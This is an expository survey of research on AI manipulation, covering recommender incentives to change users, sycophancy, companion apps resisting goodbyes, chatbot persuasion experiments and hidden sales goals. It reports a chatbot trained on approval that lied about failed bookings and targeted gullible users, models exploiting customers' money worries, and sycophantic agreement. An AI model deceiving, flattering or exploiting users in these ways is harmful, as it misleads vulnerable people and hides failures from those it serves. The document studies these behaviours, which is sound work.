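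In the diagram of a social media feed, one arrow runs directly from the post to the click, because people click on what already interests them. A second path runs from the post to the user's opinions and then to the click. Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path from its decision to its reward passes through that thing. The second path meets this condition, so an incentive to change the user's opinions is possible. Whether the system has that incentive, and how strong it is, depends on numbers that the diagram doesn't include.

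Suppose a recommender can show a user balanced posts or outrage posts for two days. Balanced posts earn 0.6 a day. Outrage posts earn only 0.5 on the first day, but they change the user so that more outrage posts earn 0.9 on the second.

| | Day one | Day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Outrage posts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A system that looks only one day ahead chooses balance, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The user is unchanged the next morning, so it chooses balance again, for a total of 1.2. A system that maximises the two-day total accepts 0.1 less on the first day to get 0.3 more on the second, for a total of 1.4. It can make this choice even if nobody at the company wants an angrier user and the program has no concept of anger.

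If the change lasts, the incentive grows with time. A month of outrage yields a total reward of 0.5 + 29 × 0.9 = 26.6, compared with 18 for a month of balance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved more generally that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could.

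Making a system look only one day ahead does not reliably prevent manipulation. Suppose a misleading headline earns 0.7 today but leaves the user so distrustful that any post earns 0.3 tomorrow. A short-sighted system chooses the headline and ends with a total of 1.0, while one that plans for both days chooses the balanced post. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid such clickbait.

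A company can also bring the incentive back without noticing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in the training routine can reveal it. For example, a company might test two feeds for a month and keep the one that earns more. If one happened to show more outrage, the company would probably keep it, even though neither feed planned beyond the day.

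### Do recommenders change what people want?

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a program would find such a strategy by itself. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their program made 30 recommendations in a row to each simulated user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. There were five types of user, ranging from strongly left to strongly right. Those who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on posts from their own.

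With the left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts. They seldom clicked on these, but seeing them increased their taste for left-wing posts, which the program later exploited. It used the polarising effect on every type of user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built that effect into the simulation, so the result shows that an ordinary learning program can find and use it, but not that real users respond this way.

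Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite separate studies of real users in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. These studies support the claim that the posts a system recommends can change users, but they don't show that a commercial system chose posts *because* they would change someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues see a hint of this in companies having to demote angry posts and clickbait deliberately, which suggests that their systems had learned to favour them. But they acknowledge that supply and demand probably explain some of it, since publishers also produce more of whatever gets clicks.

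Kasirzadeh and Evans define a test that could settle the matter. It involves training the same system twice, once in the real world and once in a world where posts don't change users, and comparing the results. In the two-day example, the real-world system shows outrage and the other shows balance, so the difference comes from the possibility of changing the user. Only a platform could run this test properly, and it would need a good simulation of users who never change. An easier experiment, like the one proposed for testing Cohen's idea of modulation, could show whether a feed changes its users but not why the system chose the posts.

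### Training as if users never change

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. The company builds a model of the user as she was before the first post, then rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. In the two-day example, outrage now earns 0.5 a day, for a total of 1.0, while balance earns a total of 1.2, so the system chooses balance however far ahead it plans. The posts could still change the real user, but changing her no longer raises the score.

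The company gives up the extra 0.2, and there is a drawback for the user too. Suppose she becomes interested in local politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, and political posts would now earn 0.8. The old model still predicts 0.2 for them, so she keeps getting the same mix of posts. Updating the model would help, but it can also undo the protection. If the company retrains it on clicks from people who have already seen a lot of outrage, the model will predict 0.9 for outrage, and the incentive returns. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this point about models that companies learn from past user data. Everitt and colleagues propose predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

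The consequences could be more serious with a chatbot. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on what a user called Charlie currently approves of. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A system that relies on someone's original wishes may still change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes, and keeps pushing because it is still scored on his original wish.

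*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something like a person's political beliefs *delicate* when it is hard to say what they should be and deliberate influence could easily do damage. The paper's training method gives the system no reason to use those beliefs as a means to reward, but the system's posts may still change them by accident. The method is safe only if such accidental changes are usually harmless, which seems plausible for an adult who hears many opinions but less so for a lonely teenager who spends six hours a day on one app.

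Another approach, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), is to estimate how a recommender would change its users and penalise changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. The strictest allowed a system to act only if every version of the person's preferences would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In some of their examples, this ruled out everything except doing nothing. A ban on all influence would make a maths tutor useless, because it helps pupils by changing what they know and perhaps what they enjoy.

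### Can a machine intend to manipulate?

If the recommender makes someone angrier because anger increases engagement, it is natural to say that it manipulated her. But definitions that require an intention or an aim, such as those of Susser and colleagues and of Klenk, seem to exclude this case. One way to keep these definitions is to identify a kind of intent that a machine can have.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues draw on the idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The recommender fits this definition. If outrage posts no longer changed the user, training would lead it to show balanced posts, so changing her was part of how its strategy worked. Intent in this limited sense does not imply consciousness or blame, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for what they build. A critic could reply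 that the word "intent" still invites people to blame the software.

Manipulation can instead be defined by incentives and effects, without requiring intent. This approach avoids having to examine the system's internal workings, but it is too broad. A program that tries actions at random while learning might show one harmful outrage post before it has learned anything about the result, and that could count as manipulation. Some definitions of this kind would also count a sad story that moves its readers.

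A third possibility is that the aim belongs to the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argued that people can manipulate without being aware that they intend to, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewards a program for clicks and never checks how the program gets them fits that description well. This seems the best answer to who is to blame. The machine's own thin intent still matters to engineers, because a system that has learned to get more reward by changing the user may find another way to cause the same change when engineers block the first.

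### Chatbots that learned from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot learned to manipulate simulated users, though nobody intended it to. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, much as people click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

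In one setting, simulated users asked for a ticket and the booking tool failed. They gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users in the second setting susceptible, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. A tester who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a susceptible user, which helps explain why standard tests for flattery and toxic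 language found no difference.

Filtering the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, when a second model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk users out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

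The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes included a plan to manipulate her for her own benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

Training caused the harmful behaviour, since nearly all of it was absent beforehand and developed as the ratings rewarded it. The experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such answers, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made their simulated users do so. They also admit that some of the set-up was unrealistic, and the models are several generations old. The experiment did establish that a developer can produce targeted manipulation by rewarding a model for winning approval from people who sometimes approve of harmful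 answers.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a model that would normally answer C may answer B because the user has said she thinks the answer is B. Developers generally train chatbots in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that raters prefer. Many researchers blamed this last stage for sycophancy, because raters often like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) accepts that this stage can strengthen sycophancy but describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, and says it did not cleanly separate the causes.

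Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. They ran three tests on each model, for a total of nine comparisons. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92 percent of their score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

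The models showed some of this behaviour after learning only to predict text. All three sided with a user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing randomly between the two options. Imitating example answers then raised SmolLM3's score on a test of personal advice from 41 to 77 percent, and the score fell to 74 after preference training. Later stages can still matter. Another model, OLMo 3, rose from 82 to 94 percent on the opinion test during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, an increase that is hard to attribute to raters' preference for flattery.

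Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why earlier studies disagreed. A model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion has a larger effect than the model's initial preference for its own answer. Suppose a suggestion shifts two models by 2 points toward the user's answer. A model that initially favored its own answer by 1 point will switch, but one that favored it by 3 points won't. The second model looks less sycophantic, even though the suggestion shifted both equally.

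Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families, measuring deference to a claim in the question separately from giving way in conversation. Every model trained only to predict text deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim moved these models more than an unreliable person's did. Giving way in conversation arose mainly in later training. When a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave way more often.

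This seems to conflict with a finding by Yang and colleagues that OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure more often before the imitation stage than after it. But the tests differed: Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to detailed justifications and citations, which may change a model's answer for reasons that have little to do with pleasing anyone.

Much of the sycophancy in these models comes from imitating text and from the developers' choice of example answers, while later training adds a tendency to back down. The models are all small, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems, whose developers rarely publish intermediate versions.

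Sycophancy also isn't always manipulation. It can be sensible to trust a professor more than a stranger when weighing evidence. But when an objection named another answer, most of the later-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which is harder to defend. By Klenk's definition, agreeing with a user in this way is careless influence, because the agreement doesn't depend on whether she has good reasons for her belief. Measuring how much such agreement changes people's beliefs would require controlled studies with real users.

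### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two people classified them.

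PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 percent of the farewells, Talkie to 57, Replika to 31, Character.ai to 26.5 and Chai to 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did. The published average of 37 percent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies appealed to the user's guilt, hinted at something they would miss, or described holding them back.

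To test whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, then choose a farewell from a list and send it. The chatbot answered with a randomly assigned message, and people could then leave or keep talking. When the chatbot simply said goodbye, they stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. After a plea that it existed solely for the user, they stayed 42 seconds.

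The gain is large in relative terms but is less than a minute and a half. Most of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. People's ratings of their own feelings suggest that the hint of something more worked by making them curious, while other tactics provoked angry replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, so the appeal to guilt apparently didn't work by making them feel guilty. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

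In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app. The guilt-inducing plea and the message about grabbing the user's arm made them more inclined to quit and to warn others. The hint had no detectable effect on either, although it had kept people longest. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore tend to drop the plea and the grabbing message but keep the hint.

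The hint fits the stricter definitions of manipulation best, because people may not recognise it as a way to keep them from leaving. The plea works openly, as Janice's father does, and would count as manipulation under Klenk's definition but probably not under that of Susser and colleagues. Even "No, you're not going" isn't coercion, since the user can close the app.

De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether the behaviour comes from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or from later fine-tuning. The models may also be imitating fiction. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character playing a jealous lover may say what jealous lovers say in stories. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without such replies, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to identify the cause. A company could find out by giving the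 same farewells to its model with and without the character's instructions, and to versions from before and after any training on how long users stay.

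## How far can a chatbot change what people believe and do?

The most effective parting message in the companion-app experiment kept people talking for about a minute and a half. Changing someone's beliefs or spending is a bigger step, but experiments with thousands of people since 2025 clearly show that chatbots can do both. Researchers have a harder time establishing how much of the change comes from manipulation, because a chatbot that manipulates usually also gives honest arguments in the same conversation.

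### Policies, funds and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

In the policy experiments, participants first rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. One proposal in Britain was that the police should use live facial recognition in public places. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. In the first, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side using particular manipulative tactics. In the second, the chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive participants. The third group had no chatbot and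 turned over six cards with arguments for one side.

After the cards, or at least five exchanges with the chatbot, she rated the proposal again. She could then sign a petition and give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group that shared her view. The researchers had invented the group, and explained this afterwards. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They decided whether to stake a £1 bonus on that division, and whether to discuss it with a financial adviser. In the health experiments, people compared two fictitious supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial of one, or ask to consult a health adviser.

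The study measured belief in two ways. People who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The rest counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 40 to 20 when the chatbot argued against the proposal.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as *odds ratios*. In finance, 327 people switched to the fund that the manipulative chatbot promoted and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who switched rose from 35 percent with the cards to 65 percent with the chatbot, so they were less than twice as likely to switch, not 3.44 times as likely.

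The table compares each chatbot with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and parentheses mark results that chance could easily explain.

| Outcome and chatbot's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides, hidden goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | (0.79) |
| Strengthened view, told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | (1.04) |
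| Strengthened view, hidden goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Signed petition or sought adviser, told to manipulate | 1.34 | (1.20) | (1.07) |
| Signed petition or sought adviser, hidden goal only | 1.25 | (1.16) | (1.05) |
| Committed money, told to manipulate | (1.25) | 1.52 | (1.16) |
| Committed money, hidden goal only | (1.25) | 1.38 | (1.02) |

The chatbots changed beliefs more reliably than they changed spending. In finance, about 60 percent of people staked some of their bonus after talking to either chatbot, compared with 52 percent after the cards. In policy, about 15 percent donated, compared with 12 percent.

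The results are weakest for health, where the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of the model's built-in caution about medical topics. The health cards also looked like customer reviews and persuaded people better than the cards on other subjects, so part of the difference between subjects may come from the cards.

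Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, although their views strengthened less often. A test on British or American users may therefore be a poor guide to how users elsewhere would respond.

### Did asking for manipulation make a difference?

The researchers had another language model check every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, taken from their own earlier taxonomy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was not. If tactics were scattered at random over five replies, about 84 percent of people in the first group and 37 percent in the second would have met at least one.

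Despite this gap, the two chatbots' effects on policy views, petitions and donations did not differ significantly. About 49 percent of opponents switched sides after talking to the chatbot with manipulative instructions, and 46 percent after talking to the other. This is why Akbulut and colleagues separate *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how much people change after talking to it. Cutting down on guilt trips would reduce the process harm but might leave the chatbot just as influential.

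The tactics may still have had some effect. With about 500 opponents in each group, the difference in switching could plausibly be anything from 3 points in favour of the less manipulative chatbot to 9 points in favour of the more manipulative one. Asking the chatbot to be manipulative also had detectable effects on other topics. It raised the share of people whose views strengthened from 42 to 49 percent in finance, and the share who switched from 41 to 55 percent in health. The researchers didn't count the tactics in those conversations because they had validated the judging model only on policy.

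The efficacy measure also doesn't distinguish people who changed their minds because the chatbot gave them a good reason from people it frightened, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy." The comparison with the cards is also hard to interpret because people could ask the chatbot questions. In finance, some may have moved their money because they understood the funds better. Isolating manipulation would require a third chatbot that argued for the same side openly and honestly. The chatbot given only a hidden goal comes close, but it concealed its purpose and sometimes used the tactics anyway.

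The results for individual tactics are hard to interpret. People changed less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appealing to fear may have put people off, or the chatbot may have used it when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the judging model was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to include hard cases.

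An experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) gives stronger evidence of harm, because one of the options was worse for the participant. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers gave AI advisers running on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and that the odds of people choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because people moved towards the worse option, good arguments are a less likely explanation for the change. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the problem.

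### Why large numbers of facts persuade

Most other experiments have studied political persuasion without asking the chatbot to manipulate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, using 76,977 responses from British adults. The models tried to persuade people of a position, and the researchers then compared those people's opinions with the opinions of people who had no such conversation.

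Each model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than the simple instruction to persuade: *moral reframing*, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and *deep canvassing*, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

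In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia (2025), evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

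*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on 10 British policy issues. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The best human group before any coaching was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who moved opinion by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid preparation.

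The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions and what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, and their average rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their length and speed. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the length of its replies, their speed or the number of claims in them, but the limit changed all three together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

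Whether giving people evidence is rational persuasion depends on why making many claims works. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, which also seems legitimate. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining them. A chatbot that relied on the third effect would be exploiting a weakness in reasoning, even if every claim were true.

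### Personal data, accuracy and time

Giving models personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one. Akbulut and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Matz and others found a clear benefit from messages that a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles. The Hackenburg and Matz studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain the conflicting results.

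Neither result settles whether chatbots can influence people by targeting their weaknesses. The political experiments tested whether it helps to know, for example, that someone is 45 and votes Conservative, which is different from knowing that she is frightened tonight about losing her job. They also measured opinions on public issues, about which most people have little to fear personally.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims in 2025 as more accurate than not. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the share was only 62 percent when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive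 effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. Across the models trained openly in this way, it also cut the share of accurate claims by about 2 points. The researchers had not asked for dishonesty, and neither had Williams and colleagues when they trained a chatbot on users' approval.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

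Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully prevent inaccurate claims. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more of them. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models have learned and so spread errors unevenly.

People seem to be bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 contest, how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A campaign that uses such a chatbot without checking its claims is influencing people carelessly, in Klenk's sense, even if it is not deliberately deceiving anyone.

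The effects fade, though not completely. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues' paper, roughly a third remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the 2026 contest again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It isn't known whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

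People also acted on what they heard. In the last part of the contest, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with the AI to get participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that general information was less effective at moving people to political action than at changing their opinions, so a chatbot's effect on beliefs is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. For this reason, the AI in the donation task used facts about what each donation would achieve.

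All these participants had agreed to join a paid study, and the political conversations in the 2026 contest typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot in their own time. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more careful, whereas those in the 2026 contest were not told whether their partner was a person. The experiments tested how well a chatbot can persuade people who are already paying attention, and getting that attention is often the harder part of a campaign.

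### Testing models without people

Many tests examine only what a model writes, because experiments on people are slow and ethics boards will not let researchers do real harm. An airline example from Jiang and colleagues shows why such tests can be worthwhile. A customer asks a company's chatbot whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the company's hidden instructions were to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

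Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 such decisions, on subjects from insurance to medical care. They first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the company's goal. They paired each message from a customer in difficulty with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other language models labelled the resulting 619,600 replies.

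The matching messages make it possible to separate targeting from ordinary sales talk. In an invented example, suppose a sales goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances as a lever from 1 to 20 percent when she is short of money, and from 1 to 10 percent when she is comfortable. The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases:

(20 − 1) − (10 − 1) = 10 percentage points

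For the nine models with openly available weights, the actual figures were 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for emotional distress. Neither admitting to little knowledge of the subject nor having nobody to ask made customers a target.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. In the open models, the share of replies promoting the goal rose from 14 percent to 54 percent under a plain instruction, and to 69 percent when the instructions also offered the model points for success. One model told a patient not to seek a second opinion before spinal surgery, citing company policy.

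The exceptions suggest that this behaviour is avoidable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies. The company's older GPT-5.4-mini promoted the goal fairly often, but was less likely to exploit a customer's finances if she was poor. It advised one poor customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

The voucher reply is manipulation even by the strict definition of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, because its goal is hidden and it exploits a vulnerability that the customer has just disclosed. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the replies, not their effect on customers, and some customers would notice that $420 is more than $150.

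An outside inspector would have difficulty proving who was responsible. Programs trained to tell exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk were right 79 percent of the time from the reply alone, while general-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62 percent. But when the chatbot was told to hide its goal, the programs trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at detecting whether a company had set a goal. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time.

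*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations by having the language model GPT-4o play the user, with a written personality and a set of weaknesses. Thirteen other models each talked to it for four rounds in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a purchase or planning a career. Each of the thirteen had a private instruction stating its main objective. Another copy of GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models never flatly denied a fact, and instead used flattery and more indirect methods.

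Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user resisted, and found that resistance fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o played the user, and the same kind of model judged both the manipulation and the resistance, so the correlation may largely reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about how a manipulated person behaves rather than the effect of manipulation on real people.

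A model's score on one test may not show how manipulative it is in general. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on six tasks in 13,590 runs. In one task, the model sold a product with known defects, and in another, a debate, it argued for a false claim before a jury of other models. The researchers ranked the models from most to least manipulative on each of the first five tasks and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly reversed ones. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

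With only six models, chance would typically shift each of these correlations by about 0.45, so the individual figures are unreliable. The tasks also measured different things. In a game about sharing a common pool of tokens, the score was how little a model contributed, which is closer to selfishness than to manipulation. Still, the rankings don't support the idea that a model has one general tendency to manipulate that a single test could measure.

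Zaman and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models. When a model could mislead others about its own intentions or future actions, permission to manipulate and the size of the reward affected manipulation most. When it had to misrepresent facts, the difficulty of the task had the largest effect. For example, sellers were less honest about worse products. The pattern held in a sixth task that the researchers added to test their prediction, in which models sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction to suppress certain messages. A test that varied only the instructions could therefore miss the main cause of manipulation in a sales chatbot.

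Simulated users can even give a wrong impression of how the chatbot behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a language model playing a participant, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent. When the chatbot had not been asked to use such tactics, the share rose from 8.8 to 22.3 percent. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse, though they were also free to give the chatbot more adversarial instructions when no person would see its replies. Such tests can compare two versions of a model or reveal a worrying tactic, but they cannot show how many people would give in, because a simulated user has no money to lose, gets no second opinion from family or friends, and does not later regret what it agreed to.

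### Conversations outside the laboratory

The largest study of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them.

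They looked for what they call *disempowerment*, which occurs when someone ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her own values. Researchers can rarely tell what a person's values are from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was following him, declare that a user's partner was a narcissist, or write every message a user sent to a man she was dating.

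Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of the total, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. About one conversation in 300 involved a user in severe distress or crisis, and problems were more common in those conversations.

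The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or roughly 700, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in a way that did not reflect their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

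Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000, false alarms would account for about half of the apparent cases of false belief. The researchers report that the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that check is too coarse to rule out such an error rate.

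Little of this was manipulation in the usual sense. Claude had no hidden sales goal, and users generally asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. Sycophancy was the most common way of distorting reality. The study also has no comparison group. A man who believes the police are following him might have become just as certain on an internet forum, and only an experiment could show how much the chatbot added to his certainty.

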